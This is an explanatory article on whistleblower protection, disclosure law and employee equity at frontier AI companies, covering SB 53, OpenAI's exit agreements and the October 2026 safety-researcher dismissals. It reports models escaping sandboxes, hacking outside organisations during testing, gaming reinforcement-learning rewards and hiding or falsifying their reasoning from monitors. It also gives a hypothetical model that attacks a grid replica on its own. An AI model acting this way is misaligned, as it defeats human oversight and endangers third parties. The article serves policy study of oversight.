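# Whistleblower Protection and Mandatory Disclosure in AI Development

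## What do people inside AI companies know that outsiders do not?

Whistleblower protection and mandatory disclosure are two legal ways to get information about dangerous AI systems out of the companies that build them. Whistleblower protection protects employees who report a danger from punishment by their employer. Mandatory disclosure requires a company to give specified information to a government or the public, even if no one asks for it. Lawmakers have turned to both because a few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models and learn about a new model's risks before anyone else does.

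Policy writers call companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI frontier developers. Here, an insider is a current or former employee, a contractor or an outside evaluator who has non-public knowledge of a developer's models or practices. The legal researchers Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often only the people who helped create a model have the information and expertise to identify its risks.

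### What staff see first

Staff see a model long before customers do. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4. Some models never go on sale. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report describing an unreleased "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps by itself), and the company had no plans to release it.

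A model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) focuses on models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own research, training data or infrastructure. A model with hidden faults doing such work could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. Outsiders may see less of such models in future. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but these researchers are close to the work.

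Staff also see full test results, while the public gets a summary. Developers usually release a new model with a "system card", a document describing its abilities and the tests it went through. The card for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reported that the model tried to escape a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task without escaping. Employees can open the individual runs and judge whether that caveat covers them, which readers of the card cannot do. A model that stays internal may have no card at all. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, found it unclear whether companies assess their internal systems the way they assess released ones.

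Weaknesses in a company's own security are even harder to see from outside. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, but he could do this only because Anthropic gave him access.

AI companies can also hold evidence of incidents that they have not yet noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three outside companies during testing earlier in the year, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the intrusions had gone undetected at the time. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered them after reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. For months the evidence was in records that the company had not examined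 closely enough and that no outsider could examine.

Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed safeguards, escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites or done something comparable. Many of these episodes were not yet public. The figure includes failed attempts, and part of it comes from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm in the real world.

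Finally, staff know how the company reached its decisions. When a company releases a model, the people involved in the decision know whether the safety team objected, on what grounds, and who overruled it. This may be the hardest kind of knowledge for outsiders to recover, because they can't reconstruct the internal debate by examining the finished product.

### The employees' doubts of November 2026

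*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. There was also debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use.

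The sources gave technical reasons. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. To monitor models, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before answering. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version.

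Both companies responded, and neither contradicted the employees' account. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic pointed to a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to do more security work.

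The article's sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the safety staff or most of it. There is no doubt that stronger internal models exist, since an Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the article contains no test result that a reader could check, so the public learned that people with access were worried but could not tell whether they were right.

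### Four routes out of the company

This kind of information leaves a company when the company chooses to publish it, an insider reports it, the law requires the company to disclose it, or the government gets access to it. These routes differ mainly in who decides whether the information is released.

Suppose a large Californian developer has trained a model called Heron. Staff use it to write code, and the company has set no release date. In a routine safety test an evaluator gives Heron a single instruction, and without further human help it breaks into a replica of an electricity company's control network and shuts it down. She estimates that the same attack on a real network could do more than a billion dollars of damage. Her managers add a filter that she believes a competent user could get round, and the company goes on using the model. (Bullock and Arnold use a similar hypothetical,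 in which the company also misrepresents its test results in public.)

**Voluntary publication.** In Heron's case, the company's executives choose whether to publish, how much and when. Developers sometimes publish unwelcome findings. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had found potentially critical cybersecurity risks in its forthcoming Astra model and was slowing the release (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later it said that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber capabilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

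Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, some of them legitimate. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of a model's capabilities can reveal research strategy to competitors or push them to speed up, and that details of safeguards can help someone evade them. An admission that a model works with little human oversight may attract regulators. They propose publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. Heron's executives could reasonably withhold the method of attack, but they could also withhold the fact that the test took place, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

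**Reports by insiders.** If the executives say nothing, the evaluator must decide whether to report the danger herself. She becomes a whistleblower if she reports it to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. Her report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids her employer to punish her for making it, which depends on who she is, what she reports and to whom. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers internally, to the state's Attorney General or to a federal authority, but it does not cover reports to journalists.

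Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation, which includes not only dismissal but also demotion, threats and blacklisting. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for AI lab staff.

The evaluator may also have signed contracts that affect her choice. A non-disclosure agreement forbids her to reveal confidential information, which would include the Heron test. A non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the company, even if she relies only on public facts. Breaking either agreement can carry a financial penalty. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights, which vests, or becomes earned, as they stay at the company. If she resigns, she ordinarily loses her unvested equity. If her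 contract also puts her vested equity at risk, she could lose pay for work she has already done.

Some insiders speak anyway. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that senior colleagues softened their words in the press and expressed fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who said that concern rose with seniority. These statements are evidence of what well-placed people believe, whereas the Heron result is something an official could ask to see and an independent tester could try to reproduce. Whether insiders make that result public depends on the courage and circumstances of the few who know of it.

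Under mandatory disclosure, a legislature decides in advance what kinds of information a company must hand over. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), prepared for California, recommended public information-sharing alongside whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation. SB 53 followed that September. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the bargain behind it: companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies get the means to check.

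SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning. "Large" frontier developers, those whose gross revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have stricter duties. The statute's central term is catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (text from the AGORA archive of AI laws, 2025). The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear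 weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

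Heron appears to fit the law's wording, but only because it acted alone. If it had coached a human hacker through the same attack, the wording would probably exclude it, since "assistance" counts only for the four kinds of weapon. Even if Heron fits, the company would only have to send a state office a periodic confidential summary of any assessment it had made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It would not have to report publicly on Heron before release. The company also carries out the assessment and writes the summary itself, so if its managers have persuaded themselves that the filter works, they will tell the officials that it does.

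**Government access.** An authority with a legal power of access can demand documents, testimony, use of the model or an inspection, so the decision moves to officials. The European Union's AI Office can request information from developers and access to their models for evaluation. Elsewhere governments have often relied on consent. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their safety filters, and that the testers found ways around the filters, which the companies used to strengthen their safeguards. Government testing can also produce public evidence. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that it had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models from the two companies, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).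 But when access depends on consent, a company can refuse it, and at Heron that would return the decision to the executives.

An inspector with legal power could obtain the evaluator's results whether or not the executives agreed, but would first need a reason to ask about Heron, a model nobody outside the company has heard of. Officials who do learn of a danger can act quickly. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend the public release of its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, and two weeks later reached an agreement to restore it (Michigan Public, *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, 2026). Heron has not been released publicly, so to stop its use inside the company, officials would need a power closer to the one the Governor of California's office proposed in November 2026, which would let the state order a dangerous model shut down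 in an emergency. The same proposal called for independent testing at every stage of development and wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

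## What does an AI employee stand to lose financially by speaking out?

Officials need a reason to ask about a model like Heron. The evaluator who tested it could give them one, but her pay discourages her from doing so. Much of it is equity in a private company. She needs the company's cooperation to sell her shares, and reporting what she knows could make them worth less.

### How equity rewards silence

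Equity grants usually vest in instalments over about four years. Many begin with a "cliff", an initial period in which nothing vests. An employee who leaves gives up the unvested part, which can be very large at a fast-growing company. If a researcher joins with a $1 million grant that vests evenly over four years, and the company's value quadruples in her first year, she ends that year with $1 million in vested shares. If she resigned then, she would give up another $3 million, three times her original grant.

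Companies know that vesting makes staff cautious. In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was ending its six-month vesting cliff, partly so that new employees could take risks without fearing they would be fired before their first shares vested.

Even vested shares can be hard to sell, so an employee with shares worth a million dollars can still lack the cash to pay a lawyer. Shareholders in a listed company can sell on an exchange, but employees of a private company usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets investors buy employees' shares at a set price. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that this control gives AI companies enormous leverage, which they can use to make employees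 sign restrictive non-disclosure agreements. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in at least two OpenAI tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI then said it would treat both groups alike.

A stock-market listing weakens the company's control over when employees sell their shares. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, reportedly aiming for October, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI was preparing its own. Once the shares trade and any "lock-up" has ended (a period, often about six months, in which insiders may not sell), staff can sell without asking the company. Until then, an employee with damaging information has a strong reason to wait, because publishing it could lower the listing price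 or delay the day when she and her colleagues can sell.

A fall in the share price would cost even an anonymous whistleblower money. If Heron's evaluator holds $3 million in shares and her report takes 10% off their value, she loses $300,000, and a ban on retaliation would not prevent that. The price might not fall, though. Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes. News that Heron can black out a city might impress some investors, but a report that managers ignored the person who found this out would more likely bring lawsuits and regulators.

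### Evidence from companies that misstated their accounts

Accounting researchers have looked for this effect in older industries. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) measured the stock options granted to non-executive staff at US companies accused of misstating their accounts. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today, so it pays off only if the share price ends up higher.

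Stock options make employees' finances very sensitive to bad news. If an employee has an option to buy a share at $50 and the share trades at $60, exercising the option would bring in $10. If a scandal then cuts the share price by 15%, to $51, exercising it would bring in $1. The option holder has lost 90%, compared with 15% for a shareholder.

The study found that companies granted ordinary staff more options than expected during the years when they were allegedly misreporting. Among these companies, those that granted more options during those years were less likely to face allegations from a whistleblower. Both results fit the idea that options keep employees silent, and the first suggests that some managers may have granted them for that purpose.

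The evidence is observational, however, and there are other explanations. A company that inflates its results may look fast-growing, and fast-growing companies tend to pay in options anyway. The researchers could study only misreporting that somebody eventually discovered, so the data would not include a company where everyone kept quiet for good. Staff at AI companies also often hold shares or similar units, which lose value less steeply than options, although the amounts may be much larger. Accounting fraud is plainly illegal, whereas a developer can run a dangerous model without breaking any law. The study makes it plausible that equity discourages reporting at AI companies, but we can't infer from it how large the effect is.

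### OpenAI's exit agreements

At OpenAI, departing staff could lose equity they had already earned. On 17 May 2024, Vox (2024) published the terms of the company's exit agreement, which barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

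At the time, OpenAI paid staff in "profit participation units", which gave them a claim on future profits. The documents they accepted on joining required departing employees to sign a general release, a waiver of legal claims against the company, or forfeit even vested units. Employees saw the text of that release only when they left, years later, and it contained the lifelong ban on criticism.

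Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and he wrote on the forum LessWrong that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He did not know whether OpenAI would carry out the threat. His refusal mattered to others partly because, under the secrecy clause, former employees who had signed could not explain their silence without risking their own equity. To learn the reason, the public depended on someone who had not signed or who was willing to break the agreement.

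OpenAI first told Vox that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told the reporter, Kelsey Piper, that this was a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." A day later, the chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the provision in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that the company had never clawed anything back, and that he had not known about the provision but should have.

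Vox then reported on leaked documents, including papers from April 2023 that gave the company broad power to take back equity or block its sale. Altman had signed them, though he may not have read them closely. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the departing employee had seven days to find a lawyer and decide whether to sign before the exit papers expired.

On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the agreement, in a message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released most of them from the ban on criticising the company, except where OpenAI had promised not to criticise the employee either.

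According to OpenAI, nobody lost any vested equity. The threat of losing it could still have kept people quiet, even if a court would have refused to enforce it. A court might well have refused, because contract law does not generally let one side add surprising new terms without offering something in return. But a departing employee would have had to risk most of her savings on that argument. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, which found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know this.

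In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had made staff waive their right to a whistleblower reward, had required them to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and had banned criticism without exempting reports of securities violations to the SEC. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. Sayidali and colleagues explain that a company can break the rule by imposing such an agreement, even if it never silences anyone. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

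OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Even if the allegations were right, the rule would have only partly helped the Heron evaluator, because it protects communication with the SEC about securities violations, such as misleading investors. A dangerous model is not in itself a securities violation.

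### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI dropped the terms, and any AI company that used similar ones now would have to expect the same publicity. California's SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making contracts that stop the safety staff it covers from making the reports it protects. The ban does not protect other employees.

OpenAI's promise binds only OpenAI. Bullock and Arnold point out that the law still allows any developer to propose agreements as broad as those OpenAI proposed. They think a court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but that the prospect of a lawsuit would deter people anyway. It is also unclear whether the bills now before Congress would treat canceling equity as retaliation.

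### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had much less earned equity to lose when he left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had worked there for four months and that employees' stock didn't start vesting until six. Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic.

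In seven posts on X, he warned that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He predicted that systems could soon hack anything and acquire real power and resources. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn.

Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, yet he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. These statements are compatible because he was objecting to a strategy that both companies pursue openly. He worried about where competition would lead: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but said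 that it was inadequate to the pressure and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. Gizmodo notes that he acknowledged he was revealing no secrets.

He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This counters the suspicion that insiders exaggerate AI's power because they own part of it. Forlini (2026) argued in Fortune that giving up the shares made him more credible. But he still had equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if talk of superhuman systems raises the value of AI companies, or lose money if accusations of recklessness lower it. Under the exit terms OpenAI used until May 2024, a former employee who attacked the company as he did could have lost that equity.

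By leaving in September instead of November, he gave up only his first instalment of Anthropic shares, since he would have lost the later ones by leaving at any time before they vested. Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked money he had already earned, which was most of what his family owned. Both men showed that they meant what they said, since people rarely give up money to repeat something they don't believe, but their sacrifices don't show that their forecasts are accurate.

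Coxon's colleagues could say similar things without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo. So we can learn little from Coxon's case about how far money deters people from revealing a specific, confidential test result such as Heron's. We also know about Coxon and Kokotajlo only because they spoke, and nobody has counted the employees who stayed silent to protect their unvested equity.

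### A worked example of expected loss

The evaluator can estimate what reporting would cost her by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. Suppose she plans to report Heron to the state's Attorney General while keeping her job. She has $2 million in vested equity, $1.5 million in unvested equity and a salary of $350,000. All the inputs below are illustrative, and the probabilities are guesses.

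| Possible loss | Amount | Chance of losing it | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vested equity (cancelled or made unsellable) | $2,000,000 | 5% | $100,000 |
| Unvested equity (lost through dismissal) | $1,500,000 | 30% | $450,000 |
| Nine months' salary after dismissal | $262,500 | 30% | $78,750 |
| Legal costs | $150,000 | 20% | $30,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$658,750** |

Reporting would cost her almost two years' salary on average, although she would most likely keep her job. Most of that loss is unvested equity. The table probably overstates this part, because a new employer might give her an equity grant. The table leaves out any fall in the share price. She could expect to keep about $2.95 million in equity, so if her report lowered the share price by 5%, she would lose roughly another $150,000.

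Now suppose she has decided to leave, and her contract has a clause like OpenAI's old one, which raises the chance of losing her vested equity from 5% to 50%. With the other inputs unchanged, her expected loss of vested equity rises to $1 million and her total expected loss to $1,558,750, more than double the total without the clause.

Averages also understate the risk for someone with most of her wealth in one company. If the evaluator's vested equity is 85% of her wealth, as Kokotajlo's was, she has $2.35 million in all and would be left with $350,000 if the company cancelled it. Economists often model caution about money with logarithmic utility, which treats each halving of a person's wealth as equally painful. Under that assumption, a 5% chance of losing the equity is as bad for her as a certain loss of about $213,000, more than twice the $100,000 in the table. A colleague with the same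 shares and a large inheritance would have much less to fear from the same threat.

An employee who speaks out gains nothing financially unless the law offers her a reward. If her report prevents a billion-dollar attack, almost all of the benefit goes to other people.

### Visas and the next job

Employees on work visas face a risk that the table does not include. The H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, depends on an employer's sponsorship. If the job ends, the holder generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, obtain another immigration status or leave the country. If the employee in the example held an H-1B, she could not stay in the US on it through nine months of unemployment. A court is unlikely to decide even a strong retaliation claim within 60 days, so her family may have to move before it rules. An employee whose company is also sponsoring her for permanent residence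 may have to restart parts of that process with a new employer.

Many people in the field come from abroad. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 38% of the top researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The figures cover universities as well as companies and do not show who holds which visa, and many of these researchers will have become permanent residents or citizens. Still, they suggest that a risk to immigration status could affect a considerable part of the workforce.

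Finding another job at similar pay can be difficult for citizens too, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. California law voids most non-compete agreements, so a developer there usually cannot stop a former employee from joining a rival. But in Britain, Google DeepMind had held some staff to non-compete terms of up to a year, Business Insider reported in April 2025. Rivals anywhere may also hesitate to hire someone who reported a previous employer.

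Jobs outside the frontier companies, in universities, non-profits and government, rarely come with equity worth millions. Kokotajlo later founded a non-profit that forecasts AI development. Coxon, who had criticised both of his former employers for taking part in the same race, said he was leaving the industry.

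## How do dismissals and investigations affect willingness to report?

In the worked example, most of the Heron evaluator's expected loss came from her guess that there was a 30% chance the company would dismiss her. She would probably base that guess on what had happened to colleagues who raised concerns, so one dismissal can change the decisions of people who weren't involved. Each extra percentage point of risk adds $17,625 in unvested equity and lost salary to her expected loss. If she saw a guard walk a colleague out of the building and raised her guess to 45%, her total expected loss would rise by about $264,000, to $923,000.

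### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, and The Wall Street Journal reported it the same day. All three worked on safety. Korbak studied how well people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning, and had helped find out why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for goals their developers had not intended. Wang was a programme manager who co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

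Korbak and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to audit the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

The investigation of the three reportedly began with a 1 September article in The Information, a technology news site. The article described a technique behind Astra that was said to improve its performance while making its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak and set out to find the source. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security staff met with the researchers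 later that month. They asked each researcher for access to their personal phone, and then to see any chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

The security team reportedly found that chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages, a setting that deletes messages after a chosen time. An investigator may see this as an attempt to hide something, but many people use the setting out of habit, and either person in a Signal chat can turn it on for both. The deleted messages might have incriminated the researchers or cleared them.

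OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. On 1 October it said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear policy violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote on X on 9 October that a thorough investigation had established the violations. OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

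Even the subject of the alleged leak is unclear. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which may or may not be the model designs mentioned in the Journal's account.

The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak wrote that the company told him, in person and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an 8 October open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. They say Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood.

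Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He had been trying to get rival companies to commit jointly to keeping their models' reasoning readable, which would have been difficult without talking to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

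Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages were mixed with her own in her inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

Neither OpenAI nor the researchers dispute that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, and the researchers themselves say that Balesni shared materials outside the company and Wang opened the email. The two sides disagree about whether any of this broke a rule. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and they deny being The Information's source. They also disagree with the company about why it dismissed them. Balesni believes it was for putting safety ahead of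 the company's near-term interests.

Both sides could be partly right. Korbak might have told METR more than his managers wanted, in good faith, during an investigation that had few settled rules. Balesni removed what he considered sensitive, but OpenAI may have used a different standard. An outsider could judge this only by seeing the materials and the policies in force when he shared them. None of the three people claims to have been reporting wrongdoing at the time of the alleged violations, so it is not clear that they were whistleblowers. Existing law probably does not protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

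### The chilling effect

In their letter, Korbak and his colleagues say that the dismissals, and what people inside and outside OpenAI have said about them, made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their argument depends mainly on employees' uncertainty about what is forbidden. An employee who knows she must not discuss model architecture with METR can still discuss test results, but if she doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong, the safest course is to avoid outside evaluators altogether. The researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with such groups and to keep its promise to embed outside auditors in the company.

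The phone checks may discourage people even more than the dismissals. An employee's personal phone can hold messages to a lawyer, a journalist or a state official. If the Heron evaluator expects her employer to ask for her phone during a leak investigation, she has to worry that the company will find evidence of a lawful report. She could refuse to unlock the phone, but she might reasonably expect a refusal to count against her.

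Critics also pointed to the timing of the dismissals. On 12 September, Sam Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so.

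A company can reasonably invite auditors in through an agreed channel and still forbid its staff to send them material privately, as a bank does with its auditors. This argument is stronger for private Signal chats than for Korbak's contact with METR, because Korbak was part of the agreed channel.

The three researchers described the mood inside OpenAI after losing their jobs, and they have an interest in showing that the company treated them badly. Nobody has published a count of concerns raised before and after 1 October. More than two dozen sources still described the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic to Axios in November, but they did so anonymously. If the dismissals pushed staff to talk anonymously to reporters instead of openly to evaluators, the public may hear just as many warnings but be less able to check them.

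### The letter from twenty House Democrats

When the dismissals were first reported, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers, though nobody outside the company yet knew what the three had allegedly shared. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

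The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to their letter, the company had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and they asked it to promise to keep that pause until independent oversight was in place.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. It had no legal duty to send one, because members of Congress writing on their own behalf, unlike a committee with a subpoena, cannot compel an answer. In an earlier letter, sent in August, Representative Casar led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both companies answered, but Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) complains that neither gave the information the members requested. The questions about the dismissals are harder to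 answer in public, since a former employee might sue for defamation if the company describes her misconduct in detail.

### Why it is hard to prove a motive

In April 2024, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had first removed the sensitive details and that colleagues often sought feedback this way.

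He also described an earlier memo, shared with board members, warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. By his account, the company told him that this memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI said that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. Internal politics is another possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* notes that he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. He could have been fired for the document, the memo, the alliance or all three.

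In the other case, OpenAI's stated reason had nothing to do with information. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", KFGO reported. Her being right about the product would not settle whether the accusation was true, and even if it was, the company might have been more lenient with an executive who supported the product.

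Proving retaliation means working out whether the company would have dismissed an employee who did the same thing but had never raised a concern. Lawyers look for indirect evidence, such as a dismissal soon after a complaint, an explanation that keeps changing, or colleagues who broke the same rule and kept their jobs. Most of this evidence is in the employer's files.

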